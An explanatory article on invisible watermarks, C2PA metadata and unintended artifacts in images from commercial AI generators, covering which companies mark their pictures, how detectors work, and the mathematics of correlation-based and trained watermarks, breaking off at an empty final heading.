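# Hidden watermarks and high-frequency artifacts in images from large commercial generators, and whether people can see them

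## What is a hidden watermark, and how does it differ from an artifact?

The companies behind commercial image generators, such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, usually mark their pictures so that others can identify the source. A hidden watermark, or *invisible watermark*, is a small, deliberate change to the pixels that a matching detector can read but that people are not meant to notice. An *artifact* is an unintended flaw or pattern left by the model or by later processing. Both can be faint and fine-grained, so people who zoom in on a generated picture and find a strange texture often cannot tell which of the two they have found.

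### What one picture may carry

If someone asks Gemini for a photograph of a running shoe on a plain white background, the image may have a small logo in one corner, and the file may include a signed record of the tool that made it. The pixels may also contain an invisible watermark, and the white background may have a faint repeating texture that serves no purpose. The logo, the record and the watermark are *provenance signals*, meaning anything attached to or embedded in a file that shows where it came from.

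The logo is a visible mark, which NIST, the US government's standards institute, calls an overt watermark, meaning one that people perceive directly. Google announced on 14 August 2026, in a post that Android Authority reproduced, that Gemini users could switch off the visible mark, but that the invisible watermark and the metadata would remain. OpenAI says ChatGPT users can get a visible mark by asking for one in the prompt.

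The signed record, called *C2PA metadata* or Content Credentials, follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body. It can show which tool created or edited the file, and when. Camera manufacturers and news organisations use the same standard for real photographs, so finding such a record does not by itself mean that a picture is generated, and one has to read what is in it.

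An invisible watermark is in an image's pixels, whereas metadata is in a separate part of the file. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, define a watermark as an intentionally injected signal or structural modification. Only the word "intentionally" excludes artifacts from this definition. Some watermarks show only that they are present, while others also carry a string of bits, the *payload*, which might identify the model. The best-known system is SynthID, a family of watermarks from Google DeepMind that OpenAI also uses, in which one trained program writes the mark and another looks for it.

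An artifact can be as obvious as a malformed hand or as faint as a grid of brightness changes too weak for anyone to see. When software can identify a model from the regularities left in its pictures, researchers call those regularities the model's *fingerprint*. The Content Authenticity Initiative's developer guide, *Durable Content Credentials*, instead uses "fingerprint" for a code that software computes from a particular file in order to find that file again. Here, the word always means the trace of a model.

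| | Who can perceive it | What typically destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible mark | Any viewer | Cropping or retouching |
| C2PA metadata | Any software that reads the standard | Screenshots, file conversion, upload to a platform that strips it |
| Invisible watermark | The matching detector | Heavy cropping, strong compression, added noise |
| Artifact | Sometimes a viewer, sometimes only software that analyses the pixels | Compression, blurring, resizing |

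A screenshot copies the pixel values on the screen more or less intact into a new file, so it loses the original file's metadata but may keep the watermark. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) note in *SynthID-Image*, the technical account of Google's system, that metadata is often lost by accident. OpenAI puts both signals on the images it generates because the metadata gives more detail and the watermark is more likely to survive.

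Changing an image can weaken a signal in its pixels without destroying it. When Google launched SynthID, Gowal and Kohli (2023) wrote in *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* that the mark remained detectable after filters, colour changes and the compression common in JPEG files, but was not foolproof against extreme manipulation. In its guidance to customers, OpenAI lists screenshots among the changes its watermarks can withstand, but also warns that a screenshot or a conversion to JPEG may make signals harder to detect. Both statements can be true because a mark can weaken considerably before a detector fails to find it. Artifacts are not designed to survive such changes, and *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) describes pixel-level artifact signals as fragile under ordinary compression, blurring and resizing.

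### Pixels, spatial frequency and the spectrum

A digital picture is a grid of numbers. *Pixel Values* (Fisher, Perkins and colleagues, 2003) describes the usual format, in which each pixel of a grey image has a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour pixel has three such numbers, for red, green and blue. Hardly anyone could see a pixel change from 200 to 201. One of the simplest invisible watermarks makes changes this small, storing information in the last binary digit of chosen pixels. It is easy to lose, because compression or rescaling disturbs those digits.

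Patterns in the grid have a *spatial frequency*, which is how rapidly brightness or colour varies across the image. A clear sky changes slowly and has mostly low frequencies. Hair, fabric and film grain change within a few pixels and have high ones. For a regular pattern the frequency is one divided by the length of a repeat. Take a row of pixels with these values:

130, 130, 126, 126, 130, 130, 126, 126, …

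The row consists of stripes two pixels wide, alternately slightly lighter and slightly darker than the average of 128. The pattern repeats every 4 pixels, so its frequency is 0.25 cycles per pixel. This is half the frequency of the finest pattern a pixel grid can hold, which alternates at every pixel and has a frequency of 0.5.

The *spectrum* is the breakdown of an image into its spatial frequencies. Software computes it with the Fourier transform, which for a row of $N$ pixels with values $x(0), \dots, x(N-1)$ is

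$$X(k)=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}.$$

In words, the software multiplies the row by a wave that completes $k$ cycles along it and adds up the results. The sum is large if the row contains a pattern of that frequency; otherwise the products mostly cancel. For the striped row, with 1,024 pixels, the sum is large at $k=256$, which is 0.25 cycles per pixel, and at the mirror-image position that every such spectrum has. The only other nonzero sum is at $k=0$, which represents the average brightness. The University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Fourier Transform* has the same example in two dimensions. The spectrum of its picture of two-pixel-wide vertical stripes has a bright point at the centre for the average brightness, and one peak with its mirror image, each halfway between the centre and the edge.

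This explains how software finds regular patterns that people miss. Suppose the faint stripes above cover a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, overlaid with random grain with a typical size of 10 brightness steps. The grain is five times as strong as the stripes at any one pixel and may well hide them. In the spectrum, though, the stripes add up over the whole picture while the grain largely cancels out, so the stripes produce a peak roughly 145 times higher than the typical level of the grain.

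Real photographs also have a characteristic spectrum. Most of their content is at low frequencies, and the strength falls smoothly as frequency rises, roughly following a power law. JPEG compression exploits this by discarding some fine detail that the eye is not very sensitive to. Watermark designers have to account for this, because a mark is easiest to hide in the fine detail that compression tends to discard.

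### Why the two are easy to confuse

A watermarking program or a quirk in the generator may affect every picture in a similar way, so either can leave the same faint texture in many pictures, whatever their subject. A user who sees the texture repeated will naturally suspect that it was added on purpose.

A sharp, regular peak in an image's spectrum could be a watermark or a by-product of how the generator makes the image. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (Zhang, Karaman and Chang, 2019) examined pictures from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator trained to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The spectrum of a generated face had bright spots at one quarter and three quarters of its width. With the average brightness at the centre, those positions correspond to 0.25 cycles per pixel, the same frequency as the stripes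 in the worked example. No one had added a watermark. The generator built its pictures small and then doubled their size twice, and the enlargement produced the spots.

Invisibility does not help much in telling a watermark from an artifact either. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) looked at generators whose designers had already dealt with the visible grid patterns that enlargement causes, and still detected traces of them in the spectrum. Like a hidden watermark, these unintended traces could be found by software but not seen by people. The results show that a peak in the spectrum can appear without anyone intending it, but they concern older models and cannot show what is in a picture from a current commercial generator.

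The absence of a peak doesn't rule out a watermark or an artifact either. A trained program can spread a watermark's changes over the image without a simple repeating pattern, so they need not produce a peak. Some artifacts take a different form. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that pictures from several types of generator have a slight rise in strength at the very highest frequencies, where the spectrum of real images keeps falling. *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) also cites work in which a small change to a generator's enlargement step removed the spectral traces altogether.

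Plain backgrounds make the confusion worse. Gowal and colleagues found that watermarks are harder to hide in images with little structure, such as logos, slow gradients and areas of nearly uniform colour. With so little else to look at, unintended patterns are also easy to spot there. In *4K image generation produces repeating tiled background artifacts*, a user on Google's developer forum reported a tiled pattern on the plain white backgrounds of product pictures from Nano Banana Pro, one of Google's image models. The user treated it as a fault that had arrived with a change from a preview version. That may well be right, but Google also puts its SynthID watermark on generated images, and the timing alone doesn't rule out a change in the watermark. In *Collection of GPT-image-generator 2.0 issues, bugs, and work-around tips*, a user of OpenAI's image model GPT Image 2 similarly wondered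 whether the grain in its pictures was a watermark or a defect in the generator.

Comparing the same picture with and without the watermark would show whether a texture someone has noticed is the watermark or an artifact, but outsiders usually cannot do this. SynthID adds its image watermark after the picture is finished, so its developers can compare the marked and unmarked copies, while the public gets only the marked one. Outsiders need other evidence that a pattern was added deliberately, such as the company's documentation or a detector built for that particular watermark. Even a positive detector result does not show that the texture is the watermark, because the picture could contain both a watermark and a separate artifact.

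### Three questions that people run together

In much of the public argument about hidden marks, people conflate three questions that each need a different kind of evidence: whether a mark is present, whether a person can see it, and whether a person can tell that the picture is generated.

Checking an image for an invisible mark requires the matching detector. *Google opens SynthID detector* (The News International, 2026) reports that Google opened its SynthID detector to everyone in October 2026, and that it covers media from Google and from partners including OpenAI and Nvidia. Such detectors miss some marked images and flag some unmarked ones. Engineers therefore report two figures, both unrelated to human eyesight: the *true positive rate*, which is the share of marked images that the detector flags, and the *false positive rate*, which is the share of unmarked images that it flags.

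Testing whether people can see a watermark requires comparing viewers' judgments of pictures with and without it, because unmarked pictures from the same generator may also look odd. Gowal and colleagues trained outside raters on examples of flaws from both watermarking and generation, then asked them to find artifacts in pictures with or without the watermark. The researchers called the watermark invisible if the two groups of pictures showed no statistically significant difference in the rate of artifacts. A watermark can meet this standard even if the pictures are full of visible flaws, because the test measures only the flaws that the watermark adds.

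People recognise generated pictures by *tells*, visible traits such as garbled lettering or an implausible shadow. A picture can have tells or a watermark, either without the other. Gowal and colleagues make a related distinction for software, which can detect that content is AI-generated without establishing its particular origin. Someone who mistakes a peculiar grain for a watermark may still be right that the picture was generated, and the picture may also contain a real watermark that they have not seen.

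## Which large image generators mark their pictures, and how is this known?

Google, OpenAI and Meta each say they put an invisible watermark in the pictures their current generators make, and each runs a public detector that outsiders can use to check. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also says it uses invisible watermarks, but its detector reads metadata too, so a positive result may not come from a watermark. Apple has announced a watermark, but Google's public detector did not yet cover it in November 2026. Midjourney relies on a tag in the file's metadata, and it is not known whether several other large generators mark their pictures. Marking is fairly new as a general practice. In June, *AI Watermarking* (2026), an overview of the policy and the technology, described it as "limited but growing" among commercial models, and most common for images.

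### How strong is the evidence?

A company's own statement is the weakest kind of evidence, although it is often the most detailed. Only the company knows its whole production system, and its help pages may give dates, products and exceptions that no outsider could work out. But announcing a watermark does not show that it is in use. In May 2026 Google listed ElevenLabs, a company best known for synthetic voices, among those adopting SynthID, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) again named it as a partner in July. When Google opened its detector to the public in October, ElevenLabs was not among the four companies covered.

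A public detector is better evidence. Anyone can generate a picture, upload it to see whether the detector finds a mark, and upload ordinary photographs to check that it does not give the same answer for everything. How much a positive result proves about watermarks depends on what the detector reads. Google's portal looks only for SynthID (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*), so a positive result for a freshly generated picture is fairly direct evidence of a watermark. OpenAI's checker also reads C2PA metadata, which could account for a positive result on an original file even if the pixels had no mark. When Google introduced image checks in the Gemini app, Kohli and Richardson (2025), in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, wrote that Gemini would look for the watermark and also use its own reasoning. If the app replies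 that a picture looks generated, it has therefore not necessarily found a watermark.

The strongest evidence comes from independent tests, in which someone outside the company runs a known set of pictures through the detector and publishes the counts. The news agency Reuters did this with Meta's detector. The accuracy figures in the paper by Gowal and colleagues come from Google's own tests of a SynthID variant for outside partners. Testing Google's portal independently on a large scale would be difficult, because Google limits the number of daily checks and its terms ban bulk checking by software. OpenAI, by contrast, lets developers submit images to its checker automatically and invites newsrooms and provenance researchers to apply for higher limits.

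### Google

Google announced SynthID on 29 August 2023 as a trial for some business customers of Imagen, one of its image models, according to PPC Land. It has since built the watermark into its other generators and some of its editing tools. In *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025), Google announced that it was extending the watermark to photographs edited with a generative feature in Google Photos, so a real photograph can carry SynthID if someone has edited part of it. Google warned that some edits, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background, might be too small to mark.

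Google's published totals give an idea of the scale, though they do not all count the same thing:

| Date | Google's total since 2023 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 10 billion | Pieces of content |
| October 2025 | Over 10 billion | Images and video frames |
| November 2025 | Over 20 billion | Pieces of content |
| May 2026 | Over 100 billion | Images and videos |
| October 2026 | Over 180 billion | Images and videos |

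The October 2025 figure, from Gowal and colleagues, may already have been out of date when the paper appeared, since Google had announced a total of that size in May. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) gives the latest figure and attributes it to Google. If Google counted in the same way in May and October 2026, it marked more than half a billion images and videos a day between those dates. All these figures come from Google, and no outsider can audit them.

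The public gained access to the detector in stages. In May 2025 Google offered a portal to journalists, media professionals and researchers who joined a waiting list. In November 2025 it let anyone check an image in the Gemini app, and in May 2026 it began adding checks to Search, with Chrome to follow. It opened the portal itself to everyone on 7 October 2026, the date of the announcement by Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. (Rijo gives 6 October.)

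Google's public portal lets people check pictures from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao in one place. Before it opened, Gemini could find only the marks of Google's own tools, and OpenAI's site only those of OpenAI's (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Users have to sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. Google states on the portal that "This is not a general AI detector", so it will not recognise pictures from companies outside the scheme.

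Google added C2PA metadata to its image generators after the watermark, starting in November 2025 with Nano Banana Pro in the Gemini app and two business services. Gemini also puts a visible mark, a small sparkle, in the corner of its pictures. An August 2026 setting lets users switch the sparkle off for everything they create afterwards, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini*. Google does not offer the setting in countries whose laws require a visible mark. It did not list those countries at the time, but its help page for Flow, its video tool, had a similar restriction for India, South Korea and Vietnam. A missing sparkle is therefore now only weak evidence that a picture did not come from Gemini.

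### OpenAI

OpenAI's first widely used image generator, DALL-E 2, put a short row of coloured squares in the bottom right-hand corner of its pictures. Anyone could recognise this mark, but cropping the corner removed it. For DALL-E 3, the company turned to metadata. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) dates the company's use of Content Credentials to 2024, beginning with DALL-E 3 and continuing with its later image generator and the video generator Sora.

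OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0, the product built on GPT Image 2, on 21 April 2026. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the release, announced an "imperceptible, robust, and content-specific watermark". This was the first mention of an invisible image watermark in the company's launch documents for its recent generators. OpenAI did not name the method, and said only that it had internal tools to help assess whether an image came from its products. For the next four weeks, the only evidence for the watermark was OpenAI's own statement.

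On 19 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it was adopting SynthID for images from ChatGPT, its programming tool Codex and its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. The same day, OpenAI opened a preview of its public checker, and Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* named OpenAI as an adopter. On 8 September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) explicitly named SynthID as the watermark for the next version of the generator. Since October, outsiders have also been able to check images through Google's portal.

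This chronology matters for the many claims that OpenAI's older pictures contain a hidden mark:

- **Before 2024.** DALL-E 2's coloured squares were in plain view.
- **From 2024 to 20 April 2026.** OpenAI documents metadata in its images but no invisible watermark. When the company looked back in May 2026 at its earlier work on provenance, it mentioned visible watermarks in Sora, an audio watermark in its Voice Engine and a program that classified images without needing a mark. It did not mention a hidden mark in images.
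- **From 21 April to 18 May 2026.** OpenAI reports an invisible watermark in ChatGPT Images 2.0 but does not identify it. It may have been SynthID from the start, or another system that SynthID later replaced or joined.
- **From 19 May 2026.** OpenAI names SynthID, and the public can test for it.

OpenAI's own account does not support the claim that DALL-E 3 pictures, or ChatGPT pictures from 2025, contain an invisible watermark. The account does not rule out a hidden mark either, because OpenAI mentions that it had continued to "test and research" its methods, and a company can run trials without announcing them. Evidence for such a mark would have to come from the pictures themselves, and a strange texture would not be enough. GPT Image 2 pictures, by contrast, have had an announced watermark since the model's release, although this does not establish that the grain users noticed was that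 watermark.

Whether a newer OpenAI picture has a mark depends on the model and how the user reached it, as well as on the date. In late November 2026, OpenAI listed two older image models, gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5, as exceptions to the marking of API output because it planned to retire them soon. A developer using one of them that month could still have received a picture without the current signals. Coverage also varies for customers who use OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and OpenAI refers those customers to Microsoft.

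### Meta and ByteDance

Meta developed its own invisible watermark, Content Seal, instead of adopting SynthID. On 7 July 2026, it announced that every image generated in the Meta AI app and website carried the watermark, and that the watermark survived cropping, compression and resizing (Meta, 2026). It released a preview of a public detector alongside Muse Image, its new image generator.

Reuters tested the claim within days. It generated 40 images with Muse Image and ran them through Meta's detector, first whole and then cropped to between about a third and a half of their original size. The detector verified all 40 originals but failed to verify 55% of the cropped copies, according to the Reuters report carried by GDN Online. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, gives the number of failures as 22 of the 40. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that the mark was designed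 to survive common edits, but that heavy cropping could destroy it.

Forty pictures are a small sample. Still, if the originals were typical, a standard 95% confidence interval puts the detector's success rate on uncropped Muse Image pictures at 91% or higher, which is good evidence that Meta marks them. For crops of the size Reuters used, the same calculation gives a failure rate between 40% and 69%. Even a 40% failure rate is hard to reconcile with an unqualified promise that the mark survives cropping.

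*AI Watermarking* reports that Meta also puts a visible mark on the photorealistic images its tools generate, and has said it intends to include C2PA data. It is unknown whether Muse Image follows both practices.

ByteDance released a preview of its detector in the summer of 2026. The EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters, reviewed the new detectors and says ByteDance's covers images and videos from five of the company's products: TikTok, the editing app CapCut, Dreamina, Hypic and Pippit. The detector uses both C2PA metadata and invisible watermarks, so a positive result on an original file does not prove the file has a watermark unless the tool also identifies the signal it found. TikTok warns that metadata may be missing, that a watermark may have degraded and that older content may predate both.

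The EBU's reviewers also tried some of the detectors themselves. When they photographed a screen showing a Google-generated image, the SynthID detector failed to recognise the photograph. We can't tell from one failure how often this happens, but it is independent evidence that Google's mark does not survive every kind of copying.

### Nvidia, Kakao and Apple

Nvidia was the first outside partner for SynthID. In May 2025, Google's *SynthID Detector* reported that the two companies had begun that year to watermark videos from Cosmos, Nvidia's family of models for simulating physical scenes. The public portal now covers Nvidia's marked media, but the companies have announced watermarking only for Cosmos video, and it is unknown whether Nvidia also marks still images. Nvidia's own detector looks for statistical traces in videos, not a watermark, so a positive result from it would not be evidence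 that Nvidia marks its output.

The evidence for Kakao is Google's announcement in May 2026 that Kakao was adopting SynthID, and the portal's coverage of Kakao since October. It is unknown which Kakao products add the mark or when they started.

In June 2026, Apple said that all pictures from the new version of Image Playground, its image generator, would include the SynthID watermark, as would real photographs edited with its AI features, according to PetaPixel's *Apple’s All-New Image Playground Promises More Than Cartoons* (2026). The new version was due with that year's iPhone, iPad and Mac software. In an interview, *Apple’s Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers*, Apple said that SynthID would arrive "later this year". Google also counts Apple as a partner. In mid-November, however, Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* still said that the detector portal would cover Apple's media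 "soon". Until it does, the portal cannot confirm that a picture from Image Playground has the watermark.

### Adobe, Midjourney and the unknowns

Adobe relies mainly on metadata. According to Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency*, the company's marketing software for large businesses began automatically attaching C2PA metadata in August 2026 to supported content that customers generate or edit with AI. Customers cannot turn this off, but they can choose whether to add a visible watermark. It is unknown whether Adobe also puts an invisible watermark in its generated images.

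Midjourney states in *Content Authenticity* that every image it delivers has a small ID tag in the file. The tag is in the metadata, and the company does not mention a watermark in the pixels. Its public checker reads the tag and confirms that it belongs to a real Midjourney image, so a tag copied from another picture will not pass. A positive result is good evidence that an image has the tag, but does not show that the pixels contain an invisible watermark.

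It is not known whether Microsoft, xAI (which makes Grok) and Black Forest Labs (which makes FLUX) mark the pictures their own image models produce. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that since 2 August 2026 California has required generators with more than a million monthly users to include hidden disclosures and provide a free public detector. This makes it more likely that a very large service uses some hidden signal, but it doesn't show that any particular company has complied.

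The table shows whether each company marks its pictures, as of the latest evidence. "Unknown" means that the evidence is not enough to tell.

| Company | Visible mark | Metadata | Invisible watermark | Public detector | Date checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Optional in Gemini, except where law requires it | C2PA | SynthID | Yes | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | If the user asks for one | C2PA | SynthID, with exceptions for older API models | Yes, its own and Google's | November 2026 |
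| Meta | On photorealistic images; unknown for Muse Image | C2PA announced; current use unknown | Content Seal | Yes, in preview | September 2026 |
| ByteDance | Unknown | C2PA | Yes, type unknown | Yes, in preview | September 2026 |
| Nvidia | Unknown | Unknown | SynthID on Cosmos video; still images unknown | Google's | October 2026 |
| Kakao | Unknown | Unknown | SynthID, products unknown | Google's | November 2026 |
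| Apple | Unknown | Unknown | SynthID announced | Google's to follow | November 2026 |
| Adobe | Optional | C2PA, automatic in its business tools | Unknown | Unknown | August 2026 |
| Midjourney | Unknown | Its own ID tag | None mentioned | Yes, for the tag only | Undated page |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Unknown | Varies for OpenAI models on Azure; otherwise unknown | Unknown | November 2026 |
| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | – |
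| Black Forest Labs | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | – |

### Models that people can download

When someone uses Gemini, Google's servers make the picture and add the watermark before the user receives it. Some developers, including Black Forest Labs, publish a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine what it does, so that people can run it on their own computers. If a separate program adds the watermark after the picture is finished, the picture will have one only if the person running the model also runs that program. In that case, a company's statement that it watermarks its model's pictures doesn't establish that all of them are marked.

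Meta publishes a free, open-source set of watermarking tools called Meta Seal. Some can mark finished pictures from any generator, and others are for watermarking generative models themselves, which could make the mark less dependent on a separate final step. A developer can therefore supply a watermark with a downloadable model, but its documentation covers only the software it released, and other people may run the model with different software. The same model may produce marked pictures on its developer's website and unmarked ones on a home computer, so knowing which model made a picture is not always enough to tell whether it has a watermark.

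## How is an invisible watermark written into an image and read back?

The detector for an invisible watermark adds up evidence from the whole picture, so the mark can be too faint to find at any one pixel. The oldest methods use a fixed pattern. In SynthID and most other recent systems, one neural network tailors changes to each picture and a second network reads them. Some research systems add the mark while the generator is still making the picture.

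### Finding a faint pattern by correlation

*Techniques for data hiding*, a 1995 paper by Bender, Gruhl and Morimoto, described a method called Patchwork. The program uses a secret key to select thousands of random pairs of pixels, then raises the brightness of one pixel in each pair by one level and lowers the other's by one level. Anyone with the key can later find the same pairs and add up the differences in brightness. These differences mostly cancel out in an unmarked picture, but the watermark adds about 2 to the total for each pair.

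A version that changes every pixel is easier to calculate with. Shaik, in *Improved Watermarking Scheme Using Decimal Sequences*, writes the marked picture as $y = x + \delta w$, where $x$ is the original, $w$ is a random pattern of +1s and −1s, and $\delta$ is the strength of the mark. To look for the mark, the detector multiplies each pixel's departure from the average brightness by the pattern's value at that pixel, and adds up the results. Engineers call this *correlation*:

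$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,(y_i-\bar{y}).$$

The mark raises a pixel where the pattern is +1 and lowers it where the pattern is −1, so it adds about $\delta$ to the total at each of the $N$ pixels. The picture's own light and dark areas are unrelated to the random pattern, so they add to the total at some pixels and subtract from it at others, and their net contribution grows only with $\sqrt{N}$.

Suppose the pattern changes each pixel by 1 level, and the picture's pixels typically differ from the average by 20 levels. At a single pixel, the mark is a twentieth of the natural variation, which is far too small to detect. But a 512 by 512 picture has 262,144 pixels. Across all of them, the mark adds 262,144 to the score, while the picture's own content adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 20 × 512, or 10,240. The mark therefore raises the score by about 26 standard deviations. An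 unmarked picture would score more than 5 standard deviations above average only about 3 times in 10 million.

This calculation illustrates the principle and is not SynthID's algorithm, but it helps explain how simple marks fail. An image cropped to 256 by 256 pixels still scores about 13 standard deviations, provided the detector compares it with the right part of the pattern. If the image shifts by one pixel and the detector doesn't correct for it, the pattern no longer lines up and the score falls to about zero. Bender and colleagues similarly found that Patchwork resisted cropping but was highly sensitive to shifting, rotation and scaling.

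A watermark made from a random pattern spreads its energy evenly over all spatial frequencies, so compression that discards fine detail also discards part of the mark. Cox, Kilian and colleagues argued in *A secure, robust watermark for multimedia* (1996) that a robust mark has to be in the perceptually significant parts of a signal. The system that Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein describe in *Where is the Watermark?* (2025) does this by marking the coarse, low-frequency content of a picture rather than its fine detail. It divides the picture into blocks and computes a summary of that content for each one. A secret key splits the possible values into allowed and forbidden ranges, and the program moves any forbidden value to the nearest allowed range. Nearly all the values in a marked picture are therefore in allowed ranges, compared with about half in an unmarked one.

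*ADD for Multi-Bit Image Watermarking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) encodes a message by adding one pattern to the image for each bit, with a plus or minus sign depending on the bit's value. To recover the message, the decoder correlates the image with each pattern and takes the sign of the result. The method learns its patterns through training instead of drawing them from a random number generator. In tests with 48-bit messages, it read every bit correctly from unedited images.

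### Training SynthID's encoder and decoder

SynthID's *encoder* takes a finished picture and returns a slightly altered copy. Its *decoder* takes any picture and returns a score, which should be high if the picture has the mark. Gowal and colleagues give the training objective as

$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[\,\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\,\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\varepsilon .$$

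Here $x$ is a picture, $f$ is the encoder and $g$ is the decoder. $\tau$ is an everyday edit, such as compression, cropping or a colour filter, which the training program picks at random. The penalty $\ell$ is large when the decoder is wrong. The first term penalises the decoder for missing the mark in an edited marked picture, and the second for reporting a mark in an edited unmarked one. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many pictures and edits. The condition at the end limits how different the marked copy may look from the original, where $d$ measures the difference and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference the designers allow.

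Training looks for the encoder and decoder that make the fewest detection errors after random edits, without changing the picture noticeably. The limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the change is meant to keep the mark invisible, and the random edits discourage the encoder from relying on changes that disappear when the file is compressed.

The formula is an idealisation, because nobody has a reliable way to calculate $d$. Gowal and colleagues used standard measures of image quality mainly to compare versions of SynthID, and used human raters to judge whether the mark was invisible.

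Meta has published more detail about how it trained a comparable system. *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The encoder marks a picture, the program edits the marked copy at random, and the decoder tries to read the watermark. The program then calculates how each of the two networks' internal numbers contributed to the errors, and adjusts those numbers to reduce the errors. After many rounds, the encoder's changes tend to survive the edits, and the decoder can find them.

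The two aims of this training conflict, because a stronger watermark is easier to read but also easier to see. If the balance is wrong, training can collapse, leaving no watermark for the decoder to read. Souček and colleagues therefore start with strong, visible marks and gradually weaken them once the decoder can read them. Meanwhile, a third network is trained to distinguish marked images from originals, which pushes the encoder to remove visible flaws.

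SynthID's mark also varies with the picture. Gowal and colleagues added penalties during training to make a mark taken from one picture unlikely to work on another. Marks from the same version of SynthID may still look alike, since the developers learned to recognise the marks of particular versions.

### Reading the payload and setting the threshold

SynthID's encoder can also take a payload $c$ of $C$ bits, which the decoder has to recover. The objective becomes

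$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,c,\tau}\big[\,\ell(g(\tau(f(x,c))),c)\,\big],$$

with the same limit on how much the picture may change. The training program chooses the bits at random, so the finished system can carry any payload. SynthID-O, the variant that Google offers to partners, carries 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels.

A decoder that rarely misreads a single bit can still often fail to read the whole payload. If it read each of 136 bits correctly 99.5% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get the whole payload right in only about half of images. Designers can use some of the bits for redundancy, which lets software correct a few errors but leaves less room for the message. SynthID treats detection and payload reading as separate tasks, so in principle it can detect a damaged watermark even when the payload is no longer readable.

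Many other systems have no separate detection score. They write the same known payload into every picture and count how many bits match. If the bits read from an unmarked picture were like fair coin tosses, a rule requiring at least 40 matches out of 48 would flag about 1.7 unmarked pictures in a million. Souček and colleagues calculate a bound on the false positive rate in this way for Pixel Seal. Gowal and colleagues object that the bits usually do not behave like fair coins, so the real rate may differ from the calculated one.

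They set the threshold from examples instead. They first run the decoder on a *calibration set* of $n$ pictures that they know are unmarked. For a new picture, they then calculate

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration pictures that score at least as high}}{n+1}.$$

To keep the false positive rate at or below 0.1%, the system reports a watermark only if $p$ is at most 0.001. With 9,999 calibration pictures, no more than 9 may score at least as high as the new picture. A similar comparison with marked examples lets the system return no result when the score is ambiguous.

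The guarantee applies to pictures like those in the calibration set. If the set contains few logos or scanned drawings, for example, the detector could make more mistakes on them than the designers intended. Google can update the set without retraining the networks.

### Why a mark cannot be robust, invisible and long at once

Designers have to trade off how well the mark survives edits (its robustness) against image quality and payload length. In the correlation example, doubling the pattern's strength doubles the change to every pixel, but it also doubles the score, so the mark can lose more to compression before the detector misses it.

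A longer payload divides the same total change among more bits. If the change made by the single pattern in the example were split among 136 patterns, one for each bit, each would be weaker by a factor of $\sqrt{136}$, or about 12. The score for each bit would fall from about 26 standard deviations to 2.2, and the reader would get about 1 bit in 70 wrong even in an unedited picture. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) derives a similar square-root relationship for a recent watermarking scheme.

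Engineers often measure how much a watermark changes a picture by the *PSNR*, in decibels. A higher PSNR means the pixel values are closer to the original. Changing every pixel by 1 level gives about 48 decibels. In *High-Capacity Robust Watermarking Technology for High-Resolution Images* (2026), a mark at full strength gave a PSNR above 36 decibels. At 60% of that strength, the PSNR rose above 40, but the decoder read the payload less accurately.

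Embedding more bits in a watermark can add little usable information. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) compared Pixel Seal, which carries 256 bits, with ChunkySeal, which carries 1,024. After JPEG compression of a standard set of photographs, Pixel Seal's decoder read 98% of the bits correctly and ChunkySeal's 79%, where guessing would give 50%. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (2026) recommends measuring robustness and payload together by *capacity*, the information-theoretic term for the amount of information that could get through reliably with ideal error correction. If errors were independent and equally likely for every bit, these results would correspond to capacities of about 220 bits for Pixel Seal and 260 for ChunkySeal.

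Flat and sparse pictures make the trade-off harder because people notice smaller changes in them. Bender and colleagues put the smallest noticeable change in brightness at about one part in 240 in uniform areas and one part in 30 in random texture. On a scale of 256 levels, this is about 1 level in a clear sky and 8 or 9 in gravel. Pixel Seal uses a map of where changes are likely to go unnoticed to make the mark stronger near edges and weaker in smooth areas. Marks added without enough care appear in flat areas as waves or blobs, according to Souček and colleagues.

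Pure white backgrounds are especially hard to watermark because their pixels are already at 255 and can only become darker. For such pictures, the designer can accept a more fragile or more visible mark, or leave the picture unmarked. Gowal and colleagues mention leaving nearly uniform images unmarked, but it is unknown whether Google's products do this.

### Marking a picture during generation

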